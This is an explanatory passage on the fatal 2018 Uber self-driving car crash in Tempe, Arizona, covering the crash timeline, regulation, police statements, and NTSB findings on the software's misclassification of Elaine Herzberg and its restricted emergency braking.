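# The Uber self-driving car crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, March 2018

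## The crash and the test programme behind it

On the night of Sunday 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber, the ride-hailing company, had fitted with its own sensors and software and was testing on public roads. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The crash was the first recorded in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates crashes and recommends changes but assigns no legal blame.

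### The night of 18 March

Vasquez, then 44, began her shift at 7:30 p.m. and reached the public road at about 9:19. She was driving an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe, which she had completed about 70 times before with the computer in control. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was about to disengage. She took the wheel for about ten seconds, then switched the system back on, and the car drove itself continuously from then on.

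Near the end of the second lap, the car came north from under a freeway overpass in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph. Herzberg had stepped off the median, on the car's left, and was walking east across the road, pushing the bicycle. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and Vasquez, whose phone was streaming a television show, spent most of those seconds looking down. The car was slowing slightly by then, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. It hit Herzberg at 9:58 p.m. at 39 mph. Vasquez grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

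The car carried Herzberg along the road, and she came to rest 75 feet beyond the point of impact. Vasquez pulled over and called 911. The city's emergency centre received the call at 10:00, the first police unit arrived at 10:04, and a fire engine and a medical unit followed at 10:08. *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), a Wired feature, reports that a paramedic tried chest compressions. CityLab (2019) and others placed Herzberg's death in hospital, but this report follows the NTSB's finding that she died at the scene of multiple blunt force injuries.

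Herzberg had lived in Arizona all her life. She had a husband, a daughter and a son, and in 2018 she was homeless and camping near Tempe. According to Wired, she often carried a radio tuned to the local rock station, collected frog mementos and coloured to relax. She had struggled with addiction, and her daughter Christine Wood said Herzberg tried to keep her children away from it. The NTSB's blood tests found methamphetamine at a level its investigators took as a strong sign of impairment. They could not tell whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake for her.

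### The road and the median

Mill Avenue has two northbound through lanes at the crash site, with a bicycle lane on the right. The road also begins to widen there on the left for two turn lanes, so a person leaving the median had 51 feet to cross. Herzberg had crossed the turn lanes and the left through lane when the car hit her. The road was dry. Six street lights stood within about 600 feet, and police found five working, including the two nearest to the crash.

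The NTSB recorded a posted speed limit of 45 mph for northbound traffic, so the car was not speeding. Tempe police at first gave the limit as 35 mph, which seems to be the southbound limit, and newspapers repeated that figure.

The median was 71 feet wide at that spot, with landscaping and a large X of red brick that looked like a pair of footpaths. Four signs on it prohibited crossing and directed people to a crosswalk. The nearest crosswalk to the north was 380 feet away, at Curry Road, and the nearest to the south was more than half a mile away. Investigators never established how Herzberg had reached the median. Wood told Wired that she and her mother had often crossed there, sometimes to charge their phones at an electrical socket among the landscaping. Ten years of crash records for the stretch showed no pedestrian injuries or deaths. After the crash, the city removed the bricks, laid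 rocks that are hard to walk on, and put up more signs.

### The car and the person in it

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), the division that built and tested the company's self-driving cars, had modified a standard 2017 Volvo XC90. It removed the third row of seats to make room for computers and installed an automated driving system, which consisted of sensors, computers and software that could steer, brake and accelerate the car without human input. A lidar on the roof measured distance by timing reflected laser light, so it worked in the dark. It covered a full circle to a range of more than 100 metres. Eight radars also covered the full circle, reaching 180 metres in a narrow beam and 65 metres in a wider one, and eleven cameras supplied images from every side. The software combined the three kinds of data to detect and classify objects.

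The system would engage only on routes that Uber ATG had already mapped by driving them manually while the sensors recorded kerbs, markings, signals and buildings. On those routes it handled all the driving, including lane changes, turns and traffic lights. Uber ATG ruled out tests above 45 mph, on highways, and in heavy rain or snow, but allowed them at night.

The XC90 came with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system took control. Volvo and Uber ATG told the NTSB that the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brake module could not prioritize commands from two computers.

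In an emergency, Uber ATG relied first on the operator, its name for the employee in the driver's seat. Operators had to watch both the road and the system, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take control to avoid a collision. They also had to note unusual events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard, which took one or two touches while the car was moving. Using a phone at the wheel was grounds for dismissal. Vasquez had completed the training, which lasted at least three weeks and included a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians stepping into the road. Uber ATG's trainers therefore expected jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they met them routinely.

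The human operator's duties matter to the claim that Herzberg's death was a first. Drivers had already died in cars that were partly driving themselves, including one whose Tesla crashed in Williston, Florida, in May 2016 while using Autopilot. The NTSB distinguishes the two cases by how much of the driving the technology does. Autopilot is a driver assistance system that can hold a lane and keep a following distance, but the human remains responsible at all times for driving and spotting hazards. An automated driving system does all of the driving, even if only in certain places. The NTSB judged that Uber ATG was aiming for Level 4 on the industry's scale of 0 to 5, at which the car needs no human to step in while it stays within its set area.

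Herzberg was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a car that an automated driving system was controlling. At least one person had already died in a crash involving automation, and the Uber car had a human supervisor, Vasquez. While the system was in development, her job was in practice much like that of a Tesla driver on Autopilot, since both had to watch a system that usually drove without needing help. The two systems differed for the public because, as a comment from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society put it that month, "whereas few people use Autopilot, almost everyone is a pedestrian" (Stanford CIS, 2018).

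### How Uber came to test in Arizona

Uber started ATG in 2015, when it hired 40 robotics experts from Carnegie Mellon University to catch up with Google. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, tweeted within hours that his state wanted them, and trucks carrying the Volvos left for Arizona the next day, Wired reported.

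Arizona had few requirements for companies testing automated cars. Under an executive order that Ducey signed in August 2015, a company could run them without applying, with or without a person inside, as long as someone could direct the vehicle if necessary, even remotely. Ducey issued a second order on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. It required companies testing empty cars to state in writing that the vehicles met federal standards or had an exemption, and could bring themselves to a reasonably safe state after a failure. The state's transportation department had no procedure for checking these statements. Cars with a person inside only had to obey the ordinary rules of the road. Uber's cars always carried an operator, so Uber ATG never filed anything.

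California at the time required prior testing in controlled conditions, special training for operators, crash reports and a yearly count of how often the automated system disengaged. Arizona was not alone in being more lenient. Pennsylvania, where Uber ATG had its headquarters, published no guidance until July 2018, and federal regulators only encouraged developers to submit a safety self-assessment.

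By March 2018 the Tempe centre had 40 of the Volvos, 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Former employees told Wired that managers spent 2017 urging operators to "crush miles", and late that year Uber boasted of 84,000 miles a week. Jonathan Barentine, who trained operators in Tempe, called the targets "pretty purposely outrageous goals." Business Insider reported, based on half a dozen employees and internal documents, that Uber ATG's head, Eric Meyhofer, kept cars on public roads despite widely known software problems because he wanted impressive figures to show Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi.

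### From two operators to one

When Vasquez joined in the summer of 2017, each car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other sat alongside with a laptop, monitored what the system was detecting and recorded anything unusual. In September and October Uber ATG merged the two jobs, and on 25 October Vasquez's training switched to the solo role.

Uber ATG told the NTSB that the new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that dropping the second person let the company put more cars on the road. Uber also maintained that the second person had been there for data, not safety. Some employees heard instead that the company wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles. Uber denies that cost played a part, but the two accounts overlap, since putting more cars on the road with the same staff means less labour per mile.

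The NTSB rejected the idea that a second operator had no safety value. A second person could have spotted a hazard or reminded the first to keep watching. The remaining operator now had more to do, including a task that required glancing away from the road. The work was also tedious. People who monitor a machine that rarely fails pay it less and less attention, an effect researchers call automation complacency. Operators told Wired that concentrating had been easier in the early days, when the cars often made mistakes. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. Managers then showed him video of himself still typing on the phone after the car had moved off, which he did not remember doing, and fired him.

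Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber ATG caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained nine. It found them by reviewing footage from the cameras that faced the driver's seat. The true number was probably higher, because supervisors rarely reviewed the footage and mostly did so after someone had reported a colleague. Barentine said that a single operator would normally be used only with more mature software, and that his colleagues in training "were very uneasy" about the change to one operator.

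### Warnings before the crash

Some signs of trouble had been public for a year, and Arizona officials who followed the news could have known about them. Uber cars ran red lights in San Francisco in December 2016, and the company blamed human drivers. Morris (2017), in *Uber's Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights*, relayed a New York Times report of 24 February 2017 that attributed the violations to the cars' mapping software, citing two employees and internal documents. In March, BuzzFeed News used leaked figures to report, in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, that drivers in Arizona were taking control about once a mile. Morris (2017), in *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress*, recounted that documents obtained by the news site Recode showed one takeover every 0.8 miles in the week ending 8 March,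 slightly worse than in late January.

The later figures came out only after Herzberg's death, when the New York Times published *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018) on 23 March 2018. The article was based on 100 pages of company documents and two people familiar with the Phoenix operation. As of that month, Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, while Waymo, the former Google project, reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles per intervention on California roads in 2017. The article also made public some employees' worries about the move to one operator, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018). A copy of the text on Dailymotion puts the number of Uber's automated cars in the Phoenix area at more than 150. The NTSB's figure of 40 covers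 the Tempe centre alone.

These rates are only a crude measure of danger, because operators take over for technical faults and likely traffic violations as well as near collisions. A developer can also improve its average by letting the system run closer to its limits before it disengages. The rates therefore do not show that Waymo's cars were 400 times safer than Uber's, but differences in counting rules alone can hardly explain so large a gap, and a car that needs help every few miles depends heavily on its operator.

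Uber's management received the most direct warning five days before the crash. On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving unit, sent an email to Meyhofer, to the vice-president for software and to five other executives and lawyers. The Information obtained the email and quoted Miller as writing that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the technology. In passages that Fortune (2018) reprinted, he wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that Uber should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles". He complained that operators were badly trained and asked the company to cut the fleet sharply and put a second person back in each car.

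The records that Uber ATG gave the NTSB list 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. These records seem to conflict with Miller's account, but he was complaining about operators as well as software, so he may have been counting damage that operators did while driving manually. Miller left Uber that same month. His email became public on 10 December 2018, almost nine months after the crash, as SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) reported the next day.

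## The first statements and the dashcam video

Hardly anyone outside Uber knew about Miller's email in March 2018. The public first heard about the crash from the Tempe police, whose chief told a newspaper within a day that Uber was probably not at fault. Three months later, her detectives concluded that Vasquez could have avoided the crash.

### The first two days

Sergeant Ronald Elcock, a police spokesman, briefed reporters on the afternoon of Monday 19 March. He said the car had been driving itself at about 40 mph and had not braked "significantly" before it hit a woman walking a bicycle across Mill Avenue. He had watched footage of the final seconds. According to Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police*, he urged pedestrians to use crosswalks but would not say whether Herzberg, Vasquez or Uber was most to blame until the investigation was over.

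Elcock also said that impairment did not seem to be a factor for either woman. He had little evidence for this. The NTSB later reported that an officer trained to recognise drug use had examined Vasquez at the scene and found no grounds for taking blood. Uber ATG never gave her the drug test that its policy required after a crash. Elcock's mistake, which favoured Herzberg, came before a laboratory tested her blood and found methamphetamine.

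Elcock's chief, Sylvia Moir, was less guarded. That same Monday, after watching video from the car, she spoke to Carolyn Said of the San Francisco Chronicle. Phoenix New Times' *Federal Authorities Arrive in Tempe to Investigate Fatal Self-Driving Uber Crash* reprinted the main quotations. Moir said it would have been "difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode", with either a computer or a person driving, because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway". She suspected "preliminarily" that Uber "would likely not be at fault". She also said Vasquez had told officers that "it was like a flash" and that she first knew of the collision when she heard it.

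Moir added that it was dangerous to cross in the evening when well-lit crosswalks were available, but she did not rule out charges against Vasquez, according to KTAR's *Police* (2018). In IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions*, Noah Goodall, a senior research scientist at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, asked how a driver could be at fault in an unavoidable crash.

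On Tuesday Moir went further and told the Arizona Republic that the crash was "unavoidable", according to Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*. But the same day, Commander Jeffrey Glover of her department said that the Chronicle had taken some of her remarks "out of context" and that she disagreed with its headline that the early probe showed "no fault by Uber". He said it was too early to tell who was more responsible. The headline omitted Moir's qualifiers "likely" and "preliminarily", but the Chronicle also quoted her as saying it was "very clear" that Herzberg would have been difficult to avoid.

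The police also said in a statement on Tuesday that they would examine the condition of the car, how Vasquez had interacted with it, and what chances she or the car had had to detect Herzberg (Jenkins, 2018, *Federal Agencies On The Ground As Uber Investigation Continues In Tempe*). Moir had thus publicly answered the last of these questions before her investigators had studied it.

She later said that the department "does not determine fault in vehicular collisions". AZ Bike Law, a blog about cycling and traffic law in Arizona, disputed this because officers are instructed in the state's manual for crash forms to identify the party most at fault. The blog acknowledged that she might have meant criminal charges, which are up to prosecutors. Jalopnik's *Video Shows Pedestrian In Fatal Uber Crash Stepped In Front Of Self-Driving* reported that the department had told Bloomberg it would defer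 to the county prosecutors on charges, which is consistent with that reading.

News outlets around the world still repeated Moir's words, and even the sceptical AZ Bike Law at first inferred from the police statements that Vasquez had been driving with due care. It published a correction after its writer had seen the video.

Uber said little about the crash. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, tweeted on 19 March about "incredibly sad news out of Arizona" and said the company was working with local police "to understand what happened", as Fortune (2018) reported. Uber halted its road tests the same day. On Tuesday a spokeswoman told the Tribune-Review that the company had no comment on the early police findings. On Monday Uber had denied to Phoenix New Times that its operator was a person with a conviction from 2000 for attempted armed robbery, but on Tuesday it acknowledged that she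 was.

### The two clips

Police at first had no plans to release the footage while the investigation was open, but they posted it on Twitter on 21 March. The 22-second video, which Uber had supplied, joins clips from two cameras. Both clips end just before the car hits Herzberg, according to The Verge Today.

The first clip, from a camera facing the road, shows a street that looks almost black beyond the headlights. Herzberg, in dark clothes, seems to appear suddenly with her bicycle, and the car neither swerves nor visibly slows. The second clip, from a camera facing Vasquez, shows her looking down at something near the centre console for more than five seconds without a break, then looking up just before the impact. Goodall pointed out that a car travelling at 40 mph covers nearly the length of an American football field in five seconds.

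Uber called the video "disturbing and heartbreaking to watch" and said its cars remained off the road and it was helping the authorities. Kopytoff (2018) immediately noted in *Video of Fatal Self-Driving Car Accident Shows Pedestrian’s Final Moments* that the footage was hard to reconcile with the chief's account of a person stepping out suddenly, because Herzberg was already in the middle of the road.

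Goodall calculated that Herzberg had already crossed about 42 feet of open road. At 3.5 feet per second, the walking pace engineers assume when timing walk signals, that takes more than ten seconds. Even someone running seven-minute miles would need more than three. According to the NTSB's later measurements, Herzberg was about 10 feet out from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before the impact, which suggests she had been in the road for seven or eight seconds if she walked at a steady pace.

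The interior clip also explains Vasquez's description, "like a flash". She had been looking down until the last moment, so her impression reflects how late she looked up more than how fast Herzberg moved. Moir had repeated the phrase as if it supported her own view. Phoenix New Times reported that Moir had based that view on the exterior footage, although police had told reporters on Monday that a second camera faced the driver, according to Good Morning America.

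Streetsblog San Francisco's *Video of the Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Upends the Victim-Blaming Narrative* presented the case as an example of how police often describe a dead pedestrian's actions in the most accusing terms and leave the driver's unquestioned. That fairly describes Moir's interview but fits Elcock's briefing much less well.

If the exterior clip was accurate, it supported only one part of the chief's account, that Herzberg came out of the shadows. Many experts replied that darkness should have made no difference to the car. Jim McPherson, a legal consultant on autonomous vehicles, wrote in Forbes that Uber's sensors should have detected her even in poor light. He suggested that either there had been a technical failure or Uber had programmed the car to stay in its lane to protect itself and its occupants.

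Velodyne, which made the lidar on the roof, said the same about its own product. In the BBC's *Sensor firm Velodyne 'baffled' by Uber self-driving death*, its president, Marta Thoma Hall, said the company was "baffled" because its lidar works as well in the dark as in daylight. She said the rest of the system had to interpret the data and decide what to do, and Velodyne did not know how Uber's system made decisions. In an email that the Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted, she wrote that she was certain the lidar could clearly image "Elaine and her bicycle", but she did not know which sensors the car had carried that night or whether they were working. Uber would not comment on Velodyne's view.

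Hall had a business interest in defending the sensor, and Velodyne had not yet been in contact with Uber about the crash. Her general point about darkness was sound. Her belief that the sensor had not failed was still a guess in March, but the car's records later supported it by showing that its sensors had detected Herzberg.

Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, told a convention of car dealers on 24 March that his company's technology "would be able to handle situations like that one". He was promoting a competitor of Uber, so his claim carries little weight as evidence.

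Goodall was more useful because he listed the possible failures without choosing one. The lidar might never have detected Herzberg. The software might have detected her but classified her as something harmless, such as a bush or a cloud of exhaust. Or it might have recognised her but wrongly predicted her path, perhaps by assuming that she would stop in the turn lanes. He wrote that most experts seemed to suspect misclassification, because a person pushing a bicycle with bags hanging from it has an unfamiliar shape in lidar data. He stressed that this was all speculation until investigators had examined the car's data.

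### How dark it was

Moir's claim covered human drivers too, and for them the lighting did matter, but the exterior clip was poor evidence of it. A camera generally uses one exposure for the whole frame. When headlights make a bright patch on the road, objects outside the patch can come out so dark that the recording holds no detail in them. A camera's dynamic range is the range from the darkest to the brightest detail it can capture at once, and AZ Bike Law judged the dashcam's to be very poor. Human eyes generally cope better with such contrasts. Sean Alexander, of Crash Analysis & Reconstruction, explained that video brightens what is inside the beam and darkens what is outside it, whereas "a human eye sees it much clearer".

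A cheap camera is enough to explain the dark footage, though one reader of the blog suspected that someone had darkened it deliberately. Sheila Polk, an Arizona county attorney who later reviewed the case, wrote in March 2019 that the video "likely does not accurately depict the events that occurred".

People who knew the road reached the same view within days. Several filmed Mill Avenue while driving at night and posted the videos on YouTube. The street looks far brighter in them than in Uber's footage. Ars Technica covered these videos, including one by Brian Kaufman. They show that the dashcam footage was unreliable, but not what Vasquez could have seen, because a camera can also make a dark street look brighter than it is.

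The Tempe police ran a better test of visibility at 10 p.m. on 22 March, four days after the crash and one day after they released the video. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes, held a bicycle at her left side and stood at several points along Herzberg's likely path. Another officer drove the Volvo from the crash towards her under the same street lighting. When the car was 637 feet from the point of impact, the driver could see the stand-in just off the median kerb, at the edge of the turn lane. The Arizona Republic, quoted by AZ Bike Law, gave a range of 637 to 818 feet.

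A car doing 45 mph takes nearly ten seconds to cover 637 feet. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that a colleague with a bicycle was somewhere ahead. NTSB investigators watched the test, and the agency noted that it did not reproduce the relative positions of Herzberg and the car. The distance is best treated as an upper limit for an ordinary driver. Half that distance would still have given Vasquez almost five seconds.

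Some details seemed to support Moir, because they made Herzberg harder to see. The reflectors on her bicycle's stem and pedals faced forwards and backwards, and the spokes had none to catch the headlights of a car coming from the side. The NTSB wrote in its preliminary report of May 2018 that she wore dark clothing and was crossing a section that street lights did not directly illuminate, as Connecticut Public's *NTSB* reported.

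The final report of November 2019 states that the street lights would have lit Herzberg's path well enough for Vasquez to detect her movements. The preliminary report's statement can also be true, because a person can stand some distance from a lamp and still be easy to see. The nearest working lamps were 47 and 57 feet south of the point of impact. The car came from that direction, so the lamps' light fell on the side of Herzberg that faced Vasquez. The NTSB also found that Vasquez had a clear line of sight for the 5.6 seconds before the impact.

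The strongest claim about the lighting came from Wolf Technical Services, an Indiana firm that studied the site for the Tempe police in July 2019. It measured two to three times the light that a driver with normal vision needs to see colour and fine detail, according to a report from Voice Media Group. The firm found that every street lamp had been working on the night of the crash, although police officers at the scene had recorded one as out. It concluded that Vasquez could have recognised a person crossing from 1,700 feet away, even with the headlights off. That distance has little bearing on the crash, because a car at 45 mph takes about 26 seconds to cover it and Herzberg was almost certainly not in the road that early. But both the police test and the lighting study indicate that an attentive driver could have seen her once she left the median.

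### The police report of June 2018

Late on 21 June 2018, the Tempe police released a 318-page report in response to a public records request. In it, they called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to The Star's *Uber driver was streaming Hulu show just before self-driving car crash* (2018). The detectives blamed Vasquez, who had been looking down while her phone streamed a television show. They wrote that "this crash would not have occurred" if she had been monitoring the car and the road, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

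In July Moir told Phoenix New Times that she regretted the distraction her remarks had caused. She complained that the Chronicle had taken her quotes out of context but agreed that she had used the word "unavoidable". "Perhaps I should have worded it differently," she said. She still did not know whether she herself could have avoided Herzberg at that speed.

Bill Richardson, a retired police officer from nearby Mesa, had warned in March of "command bias", in which a chief's opinion steers an investigation towards a predetermined result. The detectives' willingness to contradict Moir suggests that this did not happen. Rick Romley, a former county attorney, saw a risk that a lawyer might argue Moir had prejudiced potential jurors.

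The detectives based their verdict on a much shorter sight distance than they had found in their own test in March. Phoenix New Times reported in *Self-Driving Uber Crash ‘Avoidable,’ Driver’s Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck* that they had simulated the conditions, consulted textbooks and calculated that 85 per cent of motorists would have seen Herzberg from 143 feet away. Some later accounts say that Herzberg was visible at 143 feet, 5.7 seconds before the impact. The two figures cannot describe the same moment. At 40 mph a car covers 143 feet in 2.4 seconds, and 5.7 seconds before the impact it would have been more than 330 feet away. Phoenix New Times reported the figures separately, with 5.7 seconds as the time in which Vasquez could have been braking. She spent 5.2 of those seconds looking down.

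The detectives put Vasquez's own reaction time at half a second once she saw Herzberg, and found that she could have stopped 42.6 feet short. These numbers are consistent, since at 40 mph the car would travel 29 feet in that half second, leaving about 71 feet for braking, a reasonable distance for a hard stop on a dry road.

Half a second is a very quick reaction for a driver surprised at night, so the detectives also considered a driver who took 1.25 seconds to react. The Arizona Republic reported that this driver would have skidded just past the point where Herzberg was hit, but that braking would have delayed the car long enough for her to get out of its path. The figures in Phoenix New Times seem to belong to this slower case. Herzberg would have gained 0.57 seconds, enough to walk 2.64 feet, which is about six inches more than the 2.1 feet she needed to clear the car.

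"Entirely avoidable" is therefore too strong if Vasquez could not have seen Herzberg until the car was 143 feet away. The claim is much better supported if Vasquez could have seen her sooner, as the test and the lighting study indicate. When the car was 350 feet away, Herzberg was already in the road and in plain view. A driver who noticed her then and took a second and a half to react could have stopped in under 200 feet. The NTSB was more cautious than the detectives, saying that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the force of the impact.

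## What the car's records and later tests showed

The car's sensors first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, far enough for the car to stop. Most of the evidence for why it did not stop comes from Uber ATG, which gave investigators a log of what its software did and a playback of the sensor data. Investigators used these to build a timeline, which appears in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* and, with more precise speeds, in the agency's final report.

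Uber had a stake in what these records showed, and Uber ATG's chief of staff, Noah Zych, belonged to the NTSB's vehicle automation group, as did a Volvo director. Investigators compared the log's data on the car's movement with data from Volvo's recorders and found them consistent. They had only Uber's data on the software's internal decisions, but those data reflect so badly on Uber that the company seems unlikely to have altered them in its favor.

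### The last 5.6 seconds

The software classified every object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path. The NTSB timeline shows how Herzberg's classification and predicted path kept changing.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Path prediction or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
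| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and left through lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
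| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The system reported no sensor faults and kept tracking Herzberg until the crash, but it failed to predict her path correctly. It based its predictions partly on an object's goal, meaning what an object of that class would typically do. For example, it would expect a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. It also used the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history.

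Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated Herzberg as a new object that had never moved. It then usually predicted that she would stay where she was, out of the car's path. When a classification lasted long enough for some history to build up, the goal led the software to predict the wrong direction. Vehicles and bicycles in the left lane normally head north with the traffic, so the software expected her to travel alongside the car instead of crossing in front of it.

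By 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The software had just reclassified her as "other". It assigned no goal to objects in that class and treated them as stationary, so it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* put this at 1.3 seconds before impact and the first detection at about 6 seconds.

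The NTSB wrote that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. According to the agency's own description of the design, however, the software could classify a person as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It would not assign that person the goal of crossing, but it could still predict a crossing from their observed movement as long as the classification did not change. A steady, correct classification might therefore have been enough for the March 2018 software to predict that Herzberg would cross.

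Uber ATG had good reason to plan for this situation, since its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and it trained its operators to expect jaywalkers. The NTSB accepted that classifying objects is hard for any such system and that a system under development will make mistakes, but it faulted the company for not providing enough other safeguards against those mistakes.

### Why the car did not brake hard

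Uber ATG limited its software's braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or 0.71 g, although Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. The deceleration could also increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. The brakes therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, but the car was only 1.2 seconds from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency.

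The software defined an emergency as one in which avoiding a collision would require exceeding these limits. In an emergency, it began action suppression, a one-second period in which it held back braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber ATG told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to. The system did not alert the operator when this period began.

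After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if doing so could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

The system worked as designed on Mill Avenue. The software delayed its response for a second, calculated that it could not avoid Herzberg within its limits, and sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Investigators could not tell whether the gradual slowdown had begun by the time Vasquez took the wheel and disengaged the system. The NTSB had reported in May 2018 that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The later finding corrected that, though the alert came too late to help.

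A rough calculation from the logged figures, not one of the NTSB's, helps separate the effects of these rules. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph and was about 73 feet from the point of impact. If it had started braking at once, without the delay or the rule against braking to soften a crash, but with the old limit on how quickly braking could increase, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. Under the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber ATG adopted after the crash, the car would still have hit her, but at roughly 23 mph, which could well have made the crash more survivable.

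If the system had predicted the collision 2.5 seconds before impact, the car would have had about 150 feet in which to stop. Even under the old braking limits, it needed slightly less than 140 feet, ignoring any lag in the brakes. Such a stop would not have counted as an emergency, so the one-second delay would not have applied. The late prediction therefore did more harm than the delay alone, though the braking rules removed any remaining chance of a slower impact.

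### The braking system that Uber had switched off

Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off that night. Uber and Volvo cited possible radar interference and the brake module's inability to rank competing commands. Early coverage confused these reasons with Uber's reason for not letting its own software make emergency braking manoeuvres. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber disabled Volvo's braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", but the NTSB's preliminary report gave that as the reason for the restriction on Uber's software.

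Uber ATG solved these problems after the crash by moving its radars to a different frequency and working with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority. It kept Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking on when it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. The NTSB concluded that switching them off earlier had removed a layer of protection, because Uber's software did not match their full capabilities.

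Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle to estimate what its system would have done. Every variation assumed that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed and that the sensors worked perfectly. The system detected her as a collision risk at 164 feet, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

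Volvo was assessing its own product and made generous assumptions. The system's stated capabilities are another reason for caution. The system could prevent or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, about the car's speed, and could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. From 43 mph, that leaves an impact speed of 13 to 15 mph, not below 10.

Physical tests by other organisations support the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the Uber car's speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. According to *Reality check* (2018), a report by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Thatcham did this in the dark. IIHS had found the XC90 "extremely capable" of avoiding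 pedestrians in its own track tests, but at only 35 mph. The European testing programme Euro NCAP found that a related Volvo, the S90, could avoid an adult crossing its path at up to 37 mph.

Thatcham's test is the strongest of these because it most closely matched the conditions of the crash. The NTSB wrote that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash, which is a fair reading of the results. Based on them, Volvo's system would probably at least have greatly reduced the impact speed, but they cannot establish that Herzberg would have escaped unhurt.

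Uber ATG also ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. This version kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber reported that it correctly classified Herzberg from about 290 feet away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have prevented the crash by starting to brake more than four seconds before impact.

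This is good evidence that the sensor data contained enough information to save her. It is weaker evidence that the new software was safe in general, because its developers had spent six months learning what went wrong in this crash. A system can also avoid more collisions by braking more readily, including for things that are not there. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after removing action suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

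### What Vasquez was doing

Volvo's system was off and braking by Uber's own system was restricted, so Uber relied on Vasquez to act in an emergency. She told NTSB investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving, that her work phone was on the passenger seat, and that she had used neither until she called 911. She said that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet operators used to record events.

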